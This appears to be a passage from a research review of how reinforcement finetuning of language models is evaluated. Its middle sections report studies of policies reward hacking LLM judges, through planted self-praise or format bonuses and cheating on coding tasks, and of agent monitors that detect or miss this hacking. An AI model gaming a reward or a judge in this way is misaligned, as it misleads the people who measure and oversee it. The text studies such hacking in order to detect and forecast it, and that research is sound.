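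*Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes choosing checkpoints using only the training log. The method takes the questions from the 100 steps before each checkpoint and ranks them by the probability the policy assigned to its own answers. It then averages the training reward on the few percent with the least probable answers and selects the checkpoint with the highest average. The idea is that success on questions that are hard for the policy is a better sign of general ability than success on easy ones.

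They tested the method on mathematics, with three models of up to 1 billion parameters and three seeds. When the models were trained on GSM8K, the checkpoints it chose had the highest average accuracy, alone or tied, in 6 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. With Falcon3-1B, they scored 20.2% on MATH-500, against 18.2% for those chosen using a validation set. With Qwen2.5-0.5B, they scored 20.3%, below the validation set's 21.5% and the last checkpoint's 21.0%. Many of the differences are smaller than the variation between seeds.

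The method takes almost no extra compute, so it may be worth using on problems with known answers. But its score is an average of training rewards, so it offers little protection when the reward is wrong. If a reward model overrates the policy's answers to hard prompts, the method will favour the checkpoints that exploit this most.

### Detecting a flaw that researchers planted

A detector of reward hacking is hard to test on an ordinary run because nobody knows when the hacking began. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) solved this by planting a known flaw in the reward. One judge scored each answer against a rubric. A second judge checked for a superficial feature, such as self-praise or a particular format, and added a bonus of 0.5 when it found one. They tried each of four features on instruction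 following and on medical questions, for a total of eight runs of a 4-billion-parameter model.

They counted hacking as starting at the step when the bonus made up a set share of the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The policy exploited the planted flaw in six of the eight runs, starting at steps 68, 91, 116, 301, 460 and 478. A team that stopped at step 400 would have missed the last two. The policy never exploited the flaw in the other two runs, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature. Hacking tended to start sooner when the feature often appeared in good answers early in training.

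Standard benchmarks didn't always reveal the damage. After training on instructions with a bonus for self-praise, the policy scored 23.7 on a test of following precise instructions, compared with 33.3 for a policy trained without the bonus. On Arena-Hard, the policy trained with the bonus scored slightly higher, 10.5 against 8.5.

Wang and colleagues then gave an LLM agent the saved prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores, but not the separate bonus. The agent compared early answers with late ones, proposed explanations for what had changed, tested them with code and searched for the step where the change began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs and located its start to within 20 steps on average. Most of that error came from one run in which the feature spread gradually. General-purpose coding agents also detected hacking in all six runs, with average errors of 33 to 70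 steps, but missed it in some repeat attempts. Simpler monitors that examined three answers at each of 16 fixed steps missed hacking in three of the six runs.

This is a promising way to automate what Liu and colleagues did when they read their policy's answers and found how it was fooling the judge. But each run had only one flaw, with a large bonus attached, while a real judge may have many small ones. The six runs also can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run.

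### Predicting hacking before training

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predict which of a judge's flaws a policy will exploit first. The policy can learn an exploit only if it sometimes writes the relevant pattern and the judge accepts it. They therefore define a pattern's exposure as the number of answers per step, multiplied by the share that contain the pattern and by the rate at which the judge wrongly accepts it.

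Suppose each training step has 256 answers. A pattern that appears in 2% of them and fools the judge 60% of the time is rewarded about 3.1 times per step. A rarer pattern that appears in 1% and fools the judge 90% of the time is rewarded about 2.3 times. The model should learn the more common pattern sooner, even though the judge rejects it more often.

Lyu and colleagues tested this in 36 runs on mathematics problems, with an LLM judge supplying the reward and a hidden answer checker measuring true accuracy. Hacking took hold in 12 runs, and the pattern with the highest exposure came first in all 12. The pattern the judge accepted most often came first in only six, and the pattern the policy wrote most often came first in two. All 12 cases involved hard problems, where a wrongly accepted answer is often the only one in its group to earn a reward, so GRPO gives it a large advantage.

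Judge accuracy was again a poor predictor of exploitation. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with an accuracy of 0.979 in all three runs, but they exploited its less accurate base model (0.933) in only one.

The main weakness is that Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the patterns first. Only 19 of 174,760 ordinary answers contained any of the 14 patterns on their list, and policies without the extra teaching never exploited the judge. The method also predicts only the first exploit. In three of six follow-up runs, a different pattern had taken over by step 300. The method would be harder to apply to essays, because a tendency such as overrating a confident tone is a matter of degree and can't be counted like a fixed string.

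In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) use coding tasks with known loopholes to forecast when hacking will become dominant, meaning the first step at which at least half of the policy's attempts cheat. For each task, their simulator tracks the probabilities that an attempt will be correct, cheat or do neither. It learns from real runs how each batch of attempts changes those probabilities, then simulates a new recipe many times.

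They fitted the simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to forecast eight recipes for a 4-billion-parameter model. The forecasts missed the median onset by 11.3% on average, and their ranking of the recipes had a correlation of 0.85 with the real one. Predictions based on five real runs of each recipe were worse, with an error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because the onset varies a lot between runs of the same recipe.

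Deng and colleagues also found that policies that cheat more at the start don't always reach the halfway point sooner. This doesn't contradict Lyu and colleagues, who compared patterns competing within a run under fixed settings. Deng and colleagues varied settings such as the learning rate and task order, which also affect how fast a habit grows.

SimHack comes closest to ranking recipes with few resources. Deng and colleagues used it to find task orders that let the policy train 96.6% longer before cheating became dominant. But delaying cheating doesn't necessarily improve the answers, and the simulator needs a reliable detector of cheating to learn from. Programs can recognise the known loopholes in these coding tasks, but no comparable detector exists for bad advice.

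### Correcting a judge with human labels

A small set of human labels can help estimate quality itself. Suppose a judge compares a new recipe with an old one, and people label some of the same pairs. Sensitivity is the share of the new recipe's true wins that the judge counts as wins. Specificity is the share of its true losses that the judge counts as losses. Here a true win means that people prefer the new recipe's answer. The judge's observed win rate includes the wins it recognises and the losses it mistakes for wins:

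$$\text{observed} = \text{true} \times \text{sensitivity} + (1 - \text{true}) \times (1 - \text{specificity})$$

Solving for the true win rate gives the correction:

$$\text{true} = \frac{\text{observed} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adapts this formula from a 1978 method that uses an imperfect screening test to estimate how common a disease is. The denominator is the same $J$ that measures how much training signal remains when the checker is noisy.

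Suppose the judge prefers the new recipe on 56% of prompts, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80. The true win rate is 0.36/0.65, or about 55%. But if the new recipe has learned a confident tone that the judge overrates, the specificity on its answers might be only 0.70. The true win rate would then be 0.26/0.55, or about 47%, so the new recipe would lose more often than it wins.

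*Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses the same algebra to adjust the pass mark instead of the score. In the example, a true tie would produce an observed win rate of 52.5% at the higher specificity and 57.5% at the lower one, so an observed 56% is above the pass mark only at the higher specificity.

### Error rates belong to the recipe

Measuring a judge's error rates once and reusing them for every recipe would take much less labelling than measuring them each time. Lee and colleagues show that their formula still works when the share of good answers differs between the labelled set and the test set, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tests what happens when the error rates differ.

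Fiedler had two judges mark answers that Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B gave to questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark with known answers. Fiedler's comparison includes prediction-powered inference, which starts from the human labels instead of the judge's score. Suppose people prefer a recipe on 48% of the labelled prompts, while the judge prefers it on 54% of those prompts and 56% of all prompts. The simplest version adds the two-point difference between the judge's figures to the human figure, giving 50%. A refined version, PPI++, gives this adjustment less weight when the judge is poor.

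The next table shows estimates of Gemma's lead over Qwen in biology, in percentage points.

| Method | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True lead | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Formula, shared error rates | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Formula, each model's own error rates | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, each model's own labels | +14.9 | +13.7 |

The raw verdicts already put the wrong model ahead, and the formula with shared error rates made the mistake two or three times as large. Both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's; with Mistral Large as the judge, $J$ was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. Using each model's own error rates removed most of the bias but left 95% intervals about 100 points wide. PPI++ put the right model ahead, but its estimate of the lead was about three times too large.

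In mathematics, the differences between the judges' error rates for the two models could have been due to chance. Gemma's true lead was only 0.3 points, but the formula with shared rates put it 8.9 points behind with one judge and 5.7 points behind with the other. Both results were statistically significant. When recipes are close, sharing error rates can therefore reverse their ranking even if the rates look similar.

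Two policies trained from the same model may write more similar answers than Gemma and Qwen do, so assuming the same judge error rates for both could be less harmful in an ablation. But training can also change those error rates, as the rising exploitation rates in Mahmoud and colleagues' weak-verifier runs suggest. In those runs, labels from an early checkpoint would probably have understated the judge's errors on later ones. A team should label answers from each recipe at the checkpoint it intends to compare.

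*Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to avoid the need for new labels. It uses past human votes to model how the difference between a judge's verdicts and people's varies with features such as length and formatting, then applies that model to new answers. This seems reasonable for flaws in the judge that past answers also triggered, but it would be much less reliable for a policy that had learned to exploit a new flaw.

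### How many labels a judge can save

One of Lee and colleagues' examples assumes unlimited judge verdicts, and about 200 human labels are then enough to make the 95% interval less than 10 points wide. This example is more favourable than a typical recipe comparison because its corrected score is zero. With the same judge and a true win rate of 50%, 200 labels would give an interval about 18 points wide.

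People could also use those 200 labels to estimate the win rate directly. The next table uses the earlier judge, with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.80, and assumes unlimited judge verdicts and a true win rate of 55%.

| Use of 200 human labels | 95% margin of error |
| --- | --- |
| Human verdicts alone | ±6.9 points |
| Correction formula | ±8.0 points |
| PPI++ | ±5.2 points |

The correction formula gives a less precise estimate here than human verdicts alone. Lee and colleagues calculate that if a judge is equally accurate on wins and losses, it has to be right more than about 85% of the time before the formula can be more precise. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena data was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

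PPI++ does better because it uses the human verdicts both directly and as evidence about the judge. The saving in human labels depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and people's, as *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) also finds for a closely related method. With unlimited judge verdicts, the number of human labels needed can fall by a fraction of up to $\rho^2$. In the example, $\rho$ is 0.65, so the saving could reach about 42%. That would reduce the 800 comparisons needed to detect a 55% win rate to about 460, and the cost at the lawyers' rate from $12,600 to about $7,300.

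A judge that agrees less with people saves far fewer human labels. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) tested PPI++ on human preference data with 100 to 500 labels and found only a marginal improvement, because the model's preferences correlated weakly with people's. It got better results by identifying the comparisons where the model and people tend to agree and relying on the model mainly for those.

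A team with several judges can use some of its labels to calibrate all of them. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) reports that with at least 30 labels this usually works better than keeping only the most accurate judges, though its tests used benchmarks with known answers, not open-ended writing.

Teams may also want to collect more human labels for recipes that seem close in quality. This can invalidate the usual confidence intervals, because early results influence which answers people label. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) proposes a method that accounts for this influence.

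All these methods estimate what the raters would say if they judged every answer, so they carry over any mistakes the raters make, including accepting persuasive wrong answers.

### Error from prompts and training runs

Corrected win rates are often less certain than they look. If a judge prefers the new recipe on 56% of 800 prompts, the sampling error is about 3.4 points either way. The correction formula divides this error by 0.65, which increases it to 5.3 points. Adding the uncertainty from 200 human labels brings the total to 9.6 points. The true win rate could be from about 46% to 65%, so even this much evidence doesn't show that the new recipe is better.

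That interval also omits variation between training seeds. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) changed only the seed, scores varied about twice as much as the usual sampling error would suggest.

The number of runs needed depends on how large this variation is compared with the gain. If scores have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between runs, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$, a team needs about

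$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each recipe. *What Broke & Why* (2026) calculates that a 5-point gain needs 16 runs per recipe and a 2-point gain about 99, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 5 points.

Other experiments were less noisy. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), where AI agents fine-tuned a model for several subjects, most standard deviations across three seeds were between 1 and 3 points, although one reached 6.9. Detecting a 2-point gain takes about four runs per recipe if the standard deviation is 1 point, and 36 if it is 3 points. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two starting points for GRPO and found a difference of 2.1 points, with standard deviations of 0.19 and 1.08. The better one led in all three runs, so the difference is probably real even with so few seeds.

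A team with 200 human labels and five runs of each recipe should therefore label 40 comparisons from each of five pairs of runs, rather than 200 from one pair. This takes the same number of labels, but makes the measured difference between the recipes depend less on chance variation in a single run.
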